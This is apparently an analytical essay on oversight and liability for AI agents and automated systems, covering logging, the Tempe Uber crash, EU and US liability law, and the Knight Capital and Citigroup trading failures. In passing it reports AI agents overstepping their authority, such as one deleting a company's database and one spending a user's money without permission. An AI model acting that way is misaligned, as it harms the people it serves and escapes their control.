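A legal commentary on Mondaq objects that agents can generate log data faster than any human team can review it. Firms then mistake having logs for having oversight, and the logs help investigators after the event but don't prevent anything. The commentary also warns of gradual drift, where each action looks normal but the overall pattern is wrong. In its example, a customer service agent mishandles one category of cases for six months before anyone notices.

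However, logs can deter misconduct even if nobody reads all of them. In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance of a second measurement, combined with the other changes, altered what auditors reported. But checks have to be frequent enough to worry the people being checked, and the trucking figures show that violations persist where inspections are rare. The commentary recommends random sampling that reviewers can't anticipate.

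Privacy is a harder problem, because a log that can settle a dispute holds customers' data, the text of instructions and a minute-by-minute record of the overseer's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests redacting sensitive inputs, encrypting selected fields and limiting access to stated purposes, but says that logs spanning several organisations need more work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes different views for different readers. Someone affected by an action would see only that action, the basis claimed for it, the provider responsible and the available remedy. Redaction can destroy evidence, though. The account number in the invented case is sensitive financial data, but nobody could see the fraud without it. Encrypting such a field and giving an outside party the key would protect the customer and keep the evidence.

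In another Commission forum thread, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues in *Article 14 at runtime* that the law requires evidence for each consequential action an agent takes, and that a log nobody reads doesn't count as effective oversight. He promotes his own logging software in the same thread. Remy Wehrung replies that recording every action could become a regime of permanent suspicion, and that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every keystroke. Sirkkavaara answers that banks automatically score every transaction and pass a small share to people.

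Wehrung's better point is that the monitoring software may itself be a black box. A deployer would then be relying on a tool it isn't allowed to inspect to prove its compliance, and the result would be "regulatory theatre".

An inspector could easily test whether a firm keeps records only for show. She could pick one payment from a bank's files, or one deletion from a cloud host's, and ask the firm for the matching log entry, with the version, the permission and the name of whoever granted it. A firm that has never read its own logs would probably struggle to produce the entry within a day.

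## Does liability reach the provider or stop at the human overseer?

A log can show that a provider's default permission caused a loss, but the provider has a reason to change the permission only if it bears some of that loss. The defence of intervention rights therefore depends on liability reaching whoever can change the system. Critics think the right to intervene itself makes this less likely, because it creates a human overseer whom everyone else can blame.

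### The person nearest the machine

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies weaken accountability. Agency leaders choose the algorithm and vendors build it, but the policy presents the front-line worker as the safeguard, so the worker takes the blame when the safeguard fails. Green reviewed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents that call for people to check the algorithms governments use, and found little evidence that people can do the checking. They often defer to an algorithm that is wrong, and American judges who depart from an algorithm's advice often do so to detain people it would have released.

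Green's main example is a Black man whom the Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief, who had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, said that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green says that governments and vendors have it both ways, praising the algorithm when it works and blaming the human when it doesn't.

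Green argues that oversight would weaken the accountability of leaders and vendors even if it reliably caught errors. This directly challenges the claim that oversight creates accountability, but only for the kind of oversight he means, which is a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision. He would require agencies to justify in writing why they want an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. Defenders of oversight rights also want to place duties of this sort on institutions.

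His evidence for blame-shifting comes from a handful of public-sector cases and mostly concerns what officials and companies said, which can differ from what they had to pay. The man in Detroit sued the city, the police chief and the detective. In 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests on a facial recognition match alone. Liability therefore reached beyond the detective to the city, which had deployed the system, and changed the city's conduct, but it did not reach the vendors.

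Madeleine Elish named the *moral crumple zone* after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control, finds that blame stayed on people even as machines took over more of their work. It recommends that the law pay more attention to designers and engineers, who know far more about the system than its users do.

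### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented case is a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table draws on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

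| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down, as she has been for 0.4 seconds |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
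| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and holds back from braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

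Uber had also chosen to have the system suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, because Uber feared violent stops for false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car only slowed gently and sounded the alert, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

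The alert left the driver a fifth of a second, which is too little time for anyone to react. But she had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The driver's personal phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

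The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan for these tests. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera had filmed the driver looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, but investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Managers knew about the general problem, because in less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine of them.

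In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The prosecutor explained little, so the reasons here are partly inferred. The driver seems to have broken a specific rule, since Arizona forbids watching video while driving. It is harder to name a rule that Uber broke, because the state barely regulated the testing of automated cars, a gap the NTSB also criticised. Many people made Uber's decisions over many months, while the driver's mistake took a few seconds and was on film.

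Uber did face some consequences. It settled with the woman's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. The governor of Arizona suspended its tests in the state, and Uber ended its operations in Tempe that May. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December, it had put a second person back in the car, installed a system that monitors the driver's attention, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A defender of oversight duties would want a provider to make these changes, but the threat of liability had not led Uber to make them before the woman's death.

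### How a human in the middle can protect the provider

The Tempe case was unusual because Uber built the system, ran it and employed the overseer. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work, so the family's claim over the driver's mistake reached the company that had designed the car's behaviour. With most AI systems, the provider and the deployer are different companies. A hospital pays for its radiologist's error, but the patient needs a separate argument to hold the software company liable. The usual worry in civil cases is therefore that liability will stop at the deployer.

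Adding a person to the process can exempt a system from a rule. Green points out that EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A firm can try to avoid the restriction by having someone approve every decision without looking at it.

The overseer's mistake can also weaken the claim against the provider. American courts sometimes treat someone's later negligence as a new cause that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability, usually when nobody could have foreseen that negligence. More often they divide the damages by share of fault. If a jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the hospital and its radiologist, in some states the provider owes only the other 30 percent, even if the hospital can't pay.

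The victim's best argument for holding the provider liable is that the overseer's failure was foreseeable. The NTSB called the Tempe driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so a provider can hardly claim to be surprised by it. An overseer's failure to keep up with a fast agent can also be foreseeable. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told senators that detailed human supervision of agents is often impossible. Once that is common knowledge, a provider that relies on an overseer to keep up with its agent should expect her to fail.

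American medicine has a more formal version, the *learned intermediary rule*. A company that makes a prescription drug or device has to warn the doctor about its risks, and if that warning is adequate, the company has no separate duty to warn the patient. If the rule applied to the bleeding detector, the software firm could defend itself by showing that it told the radiologist how often the program misses a bleed. How far the rule covers AI software is unsettled. Even where it applies, the rule is a defence only against claims about warnings, so a patient could still argue that the program's design was defective.

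The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have extended the same logic to other professions. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, it would have protected developers from claims over their software's mistakes if they published how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals would have remained liable for errors in their own work. It would not have protected reckless developers. The bill relies on professionals being able to judge the tool, which is plausible for a radiologist looking at a scan but much less plausible for someone supervising an agent.

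Contracts also shift liability. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A provider can also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the customer will reimburse it if someone else sues. A contract between a provider and a hospital cannot stop a patient from suing the provider, because the patient never signed it, but it can determine who ultimately pays.

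American law also gives claimants ways to pursue the provider. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling hiring software had acted as the employer's agent and was liable for discrimination. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida court allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. Both rulings are preliminary and show only that providers can't rely on an intermediate customer to shield them from liability.

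### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. A person who claims compensation must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May set that date, and law firms often still write 9 December.

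Several of its provisions keep the manufacturer liable even when a human oversees the system. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, so the firm whose program missed the bleed cannot use the radiologist's carelessness as a defence. The manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability to the victim by contract. It also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

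The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If a start-up builds on a laboratory's model, the laboratory could therefore be liable too, and the victim could claim full damages from it. That would ease the problem that liability does not deter firms too poor to pay, which the AI Act makes worse by moving duties from the laboratory to the start-up. However, the victim would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the laboratory has a defence if the fault lay in the start-up's design or instructions.

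Victims have less protection when they are also the overseer. If a consumer's home AI agent deletes her family photographs while she ignores its warnings, a court may reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault.

After paying the victim, the provider may still try to recover the money from others. The ban on excluding liability by contract applies only between the provider and the victim, so a clause making the hospital "solely responsible" could shift the cost to the hospital afterwards, if national contract law allows it. The provider would bear the cost of the lawsuit and the risk that its customer can't pay. Its remaining incentive depends on the customer's finances, because a large hospital's promise to reimburse it is far better protection than a small clinic's.

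### What a missing stop function or log does in court

The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A claimant whose case is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In several situations the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, until the defendant proves otherwise. No court has yet applied these provisions to an AI system, so the analysis below is an interpretation of the text.

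Suppose an AI system controls a hospital pump and gives a patient too much sedative for 20 minutes. A nurse tries to stop it, but the pump has no working stop function. If the pump is a high-risk system, this breaches Article 14 of the AI Act, whose purpose is to prevent risks to health. The court must then presume that the pump is defective, because it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The court must also presume that the defect caused the harm, because a long overdose is what one would expect from a pump that nobody can stop. Even if the nurse was slow to notice, the provider owes full compensation.

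Now suppose the pump empties the syringe in three seconds. The provider can show that no nurse would have pressed a stop button in time, which rebuts the presumption that the missing button caused the harm. The missing button therefore helps the victim's claim less when the harm happens faster. She would do better to argue that the pump should have had a dose limit, and to prove this, she needs to know what dose the system ordered and why.

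That information is in the log, if there is one. If a provider has the log and refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that its product is defective. But a defendant only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A provider that never kept a log, or deleted it after keeping it for the six months that the AI Act requires, can say that it has nothing to disclose. The victim, however, has three years to sue from the time she should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. If the hospital holds the log and is not a defendant, the Directive's disclosure rule doesn't apply to it, and the patient has to rely on national procedure.

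The patient can also argue that the lack of a log breaches Article 12 of the AI Act, but the court would have to accept that a logging rule is meant to protect patients from overdoses. Or she can argue that the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the court agrees, it must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that each one it presumes is likely.

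| What went wrong | What the court may presume | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| No stop function in a high-risk system | A defect, and causation if the harm is typical of that defect | Article 14 does not yet apply; the provider can show that a stop would have come too late |
| A stop function that visibly fails in normal use | A defect, as an "obvious malfunction" | The victim must show that the malfunction caused the damage |
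| A log that the provider withholds | A defect | The claim must be plausible and the request proportionate |
| A log that never existed or is gone | A defect, causation or both, if proof is excessively difficult | The victim must show that what the court presumes is likely |

A provider can therefore gain by keeping poor records, which is the weakness Arlen identified in company monitoring. The Directive punishes a provider more reliably for hiding a log than for not having one. The AI Act's fines are supposed to fill that gap for high-risk systems, but no logging duty exists for ordinary coding or shopping agents.

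### The losses it leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these harms.

That excludes most of the harm that AI agents have done so far. PocketOS could not claim for the nine-second deletion of its database, because it is a company and the data was professional. The wholesaler that paid a forged invoice would have no claim either, even if its log clearly showed the provider's default permission. A consumer whose agent spent her money without permission would also have no claim, because her loss is purely financial. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says OpenAI's Operator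 agent reportedly spent a user's money this way.

Such victims can still sue under national contract law or for negligence, but they must usually prove fault, and a contract may limit what a business can recover. The Directive therefore puts its full pressure on providers of medical software, vehicles and household products, and little on providers of business agents.

The Directive also needs national laws to take effect between private parties, and most member states have been slow to pass them. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), apparently written in early October, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve other states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress towards the 9 December deadline. In a state that misses the deadline, courts should read existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can,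 but they can't apply the new presumptions directly against a company.

The national texts differ as well. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. Jones Day, also a law firm, reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as effectively reversing the burden of proof. Under Finland's draft, manufacturers cannot use the defence that science could not have discovered the defect at the time, while Sweden and Germany intend to keep it. That defence could matter a great deal to providers of new kinds of AI model, who often can't predict how their models will behave.

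### The directive that Brussels withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of the missing losses. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law, including claims by companies and claims for financial loss where national law allows them. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The faults it listed for providers included failing to design a high-risk system so that people could effectively oversee it. This would have tied the duty to provide for human oversight directly to damages, which the AI Act does not do. The victim would still normally have had to prove the fault.

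The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 about whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments that delayed parts of the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full set of rules.

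The dispute doesn't follow party lines entirely. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Uuk counts the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those pointing to legal gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, has said that the AI Act is enough for autonomous agents. Her answer is weak on compensation because the Act gives victims no damages, and much of the rest of it is not yet in force. The Commission had proposed no new liability law by late October.

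### Hacking agents and the American bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would apply the main federal law against hacking to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop offenders.

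The current hacking law generally requires intent, as Dickinson Wright points out, and neither a company nor its overseer usually intends what an agent does. Under the bill, liability would depend instead on safeguards, which the developer controls. A deployer's carelessness would not excuse the developer, since each would answer for its own conduct. Murphy says that the heads of AI companies could go to prison, a penalty that an employer cannot serve for them.

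When a court decides what counts as a reasonable safeguard, the developer could still point to the overseer to avoid liability, arguing that it supplied a stop button and told customers to supervise the agent. If courts accepted that, the developer would have a defence even if nobody could have pressed the button in time. The bill also covers only hacking, so an agent that deletes data with a valid access token, as in the PocketOS case, might well fall outside it.

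MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's prediction that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents. He offers no evidence for this deterrent effect. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

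Hawley is also sponsoring the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin, which would class AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers and another on unconscionable limits to liability, which seems aimed at terms like "solely responsible". *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat published another draft bill on 7 October to make it easier to sue developers. Congress has passed none of these bills.

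### Insurance and the harm nobody could prevent

Even where the provider is liable, claimants can collect only what the provider or its insurer can pay. Insurers have started to withdraw coverage for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors.

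Insurance exclusions for AI could strengthen or weaken providers' incentives to make agents safer. A deployer that can't insure against an agent's mistakes may refuse to buy it or demand that the provider accept the risk, and either response would give the provider a reason to make the agent safer. But an insurer that excludes AI entirely doesn't check whether a provider's agent has an undo period, so the provider may have less reason to offer one. Keith reports that the panel discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents.

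Under an ordinary negligence rule, the victim bears the loss when nobody was careless. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022) propose "manufacturer residual liability" in *Liability for Robots II*, an economic model of accidents with autonomous machines. Under this rule, operators and victims pay for accidents that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. This gives operators a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to invest in research that makes the machines safer. Manufacturers also include the cost of liability in the price, so people use risky machines less.

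Applied to AI agents, the rule would make the provider liable for harm that happens too fast for any overseer to prevent. Courts would need logs to establish that the overseer was careful, and a realistic idea of what a careful overseer can do. If they treated every missed alert as negligence, liability would shift back to the overseer's side.

Even with a realistic standard, the model gives a poor result for the Tempe crash. The driver was negligent, so the rule would place liability on the operator's side and the car's designer would pay nothing, although its design relied on a person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving. The Product Liability Directive gives a better result because the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation whatever the overseer did. But the residual rule would make the provider pay for harm to businesses from an agent that no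 one could have stopped, which neither the Directive nor most negligence law does.

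## What did such duties achieve in automated trading and driving?

The AI Act's oversight duties have no enforcement record, but regulators in finance and transport have required similar oversight of machines that act faster than their supervisors. Some firms' failures under those requirements were serious enough that the regulators published almost minute-by-minute accounts of what went wrong.

### Limits that act before anyone can

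A stock exchange accepts orders only from its members, so a customer who trades by computer usually sends orders through a broker's connection. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which makes the broker responsible for the orders sent through that connection. Brokers have had to comply since July 2011, though they had a few more months to meet some requirements.

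*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. Only software can do this at trading speed, so a person sets the limits in advance and the software applies them. The rule gives no one a right to halt the system.

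The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of the legal checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but it can't hand over the financial limits. It stays responsible for both. The AI Act gives a provider more freedom to pass oversight on to the deployer.

The broker must also write down its controls, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. This costs little. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* gives the SEC's estimate of about 160 hours a year for each of 500 firms, plus some hardware and software, or roughly $92,000 per firm and $46 million for the industry.

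The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all markets, which it calls the *kill functionality*. To cancel the right orders, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each one. So here the law does derive a record-keeping duty from a power to intervene, as defenders of intervention rights suppose. However, the kill functionality can't undo a trade that has already happened.

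The regulation also requires that compliance staff can always reach whoever can use the button. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update, and the firm must record who made and who approved each change. Every year the firm must assess its own systems and governance, and test the systems at twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. Senior managers must approve the resulting report, and the firm must fix any deficiencies found. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for complying.

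Most of the protection is nevertheless automatic. The firm's systems must block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes, and raise an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff restarts it. That person does not have to decide quickly whether to do so.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

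On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made a mistake that cost it more than $460 million. The facts below come from the SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router split each large "parent" order into small "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The fault arose in 2005, when Knight moved the counter to another place in the code and never retested Power Peg. From then on, the function would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

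In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When a technician copied the code to the router's eight servers, he missed one. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on the morning of the launch, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

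When trading opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and began sending a continuous stream of child orders. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second on average. Another part of its system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to the router.

Senior staff immediately saw positions piling up in an account for unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

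Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Other investors traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Each trade happened at machine speed, but the losses built up slowly enough for people to intervene. They averaged about $10 million a minute, so if they built up steadily, disconnecting the router within five minutes would have prevented nearly nine-tenths of them. Knight's staff had the power and the time to do this, but they didn't know which system was at fault. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, which the SEC thought they needed. Documented authority is usually justified as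 a way to hold people accountable, but at Knight it would have been most useful for helping staff stop the losses.

### The certificate Knight's chief executive signed

Knight had been subject to the market access rule for more than a year. In its first assessment of its controls, the firm mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its written description of the controls left out a major source of its trading and, until July 2012, a desk that had recently had erroneous trades. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed.

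In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, though it accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error, and all nine signatories believed that Knight complied.

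Knight's chief executive would probably have signed a correctly worded certificate too, and it would have been just as wrong. The SEC had intended the certificate to make senior managers responsible for checking the controls regularly, but he relied on reports from people who had not looked at the router, and nobody tested what he signed.

In October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly kept using test data when trading opened on a Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

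In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant, whom it could not dismiss without SEC staff approval, and adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, and by then Knight had merged with another trading firm.

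Trading firms have a strong reason to control their algorithms even without a regulator, since a runaway algorithm usually loses the firm's own money. An AI provider whose agent deletes a customer's database loses much less. If legal duties produced only modest care at Knight, which also had its own money at risk, they may have to be considerably stronger for AI providers.

### A typing error worth $444 billion

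Ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary made a potentially far larger mistake. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The PRA, which fined the subsidiary in 2024, explains why the trader didn't notice. The field that the trader used to check the value relied on an outside price feed that was down, so the software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58 million, which looked right. The system then produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader could click past all but the absolute blocks without scrolling down. A warning that the system could not calculate the basket's total value, because it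 lacked market data, was near the bottom.

According to the FCA's parallel notice, a further window did show the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The notice also gives figures for what became of the $444 billion.

| What happened | Approximate value | Who or what was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits in the order system rejected it | $248 billion | Software |
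| Controls at the entry to the trading algorithm rejected it | $7 billion | Software |
| Controls suspended it while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion | Software |
| The trader cancelled it | $25 billion | A person |
| The algorithm sold it | $1.4 billion | Nobody stopped it in time |

Automatic controls caught about 94 percent of the erroneous order, but the algorithm would have gone on selling the rest if the trader had not cancelled it. The cancellation worked only because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which gave the trader 14 minutes to see the position in another system. Even so, the sales coincided with a fall of about 4 percent in a broad European share index within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

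None of the people assigned to monitor the trading stopped it. The team responsible was on leave, and the stand-in did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. That team emailed the stand-in's desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

An absolute limit on the value of a whole basket would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, nine months after the Knight failure. Neither British notice explains why New York installed the limit or why London didn't.

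### Four years of warnings

The Citigroup case is the best available test of whether regulators' attention gets a firm to change its controls before a disaster, because the PRA had raised concerns about the subsidiary's controls since April 2018. The PRA first questioned how the firm booked its trades, and later its lack of controls to block bad trades before they happen.

Small accidents kept happening. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup purchase order for exceeding a size limit, and staff split the order by hand and sent part of it without the matching sale. The price jumped, and the bank lost $2.7 million. In May 2021 a Citigroup algorithm began sending about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The exchange noticed, and the bank's technicians cancelled the parent order within 18 minutes, but the algorithm had already produced more than a million child orders. A software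 bug had disabled both the control that should have stopped the duplicates and its alerts, so no monitor could see the failure.

The firm identified many of the weaknesses through its own audits and assessments. Internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders were right to override warnings. In March 2021 the firm admitted in its own assessment that it had weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised, and it listed 59 corrective actions. The firm also found that traders had made about 985 changes to a trading limit in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

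Citigroup fixed a large majority of the problems its internal reviewers had found, and the PRA says the firm kept it informed throughout. But in four years Citigroup did not add the one limit that would have stopped the order. This was partly a matter of priorities, since a firm working through 59 actions may reasonably start with others. Still, the case suggests that a duty to assess and report can lead a firm to identify many weaknesses without adding the safeguard that matters.

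After the error, the firm quickly tightened its controls, cutting the limit for a single company's shares within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The PRA required it to hire an outside expert, who judged that it had taken positive steps to prevent a repeat. The firm planned to finish the remaining work by the end of 2025.

The fines came two years later. The Bank of England puts the British total at £61.6 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined the bank's German arm another €12.975 million. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) says the German arm had lacked effective trading limits. Together the fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss. According to Zawya's *Citigroup fined 14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses*, the German arm said that the cause was an individual's error and that it had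 strengthened its systems. The fines can't have caused repairs that began before them, though the expectation of fines may have. All these penalties fell on companies, although Britain's senior managers regime was in force throughout.

### Have trading firms improved?

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the British regulator, the FCA, examined ten firms that trade with their own money under the British copy of the EU regulation. It found that yearly self-assessments were better than in its 2018 review and that most firms understood the requirements better. It judged every firm's pre-trade controls adequate. At many firms, an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's own servers.

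Responsibility was less clear. At some firms it was uncertain who owned the controls, and some lists of algorithms didn't name the people allowed to operate them. Some compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. A few self-assessments skipped parts of the regulation, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor to test them. These results don't fit well with the idea that naming people is what makes firms build safeguards, because all ten firms had the limits, including some without a clearly named owner.

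Other factors besides the rules could also explain the improvement. Firms had watched Knight lose $460 million, and exchanges impose limits and tests of their own. Customers and lenders presumably prefer firms that are unlikely to fail suddenly. Firms may have become better at writing self-assessments, since the FCA had told them in 2018 what it was looking for. The review has no comparison group, and it doesn't count erroneous trades, which would be the most direct measure.

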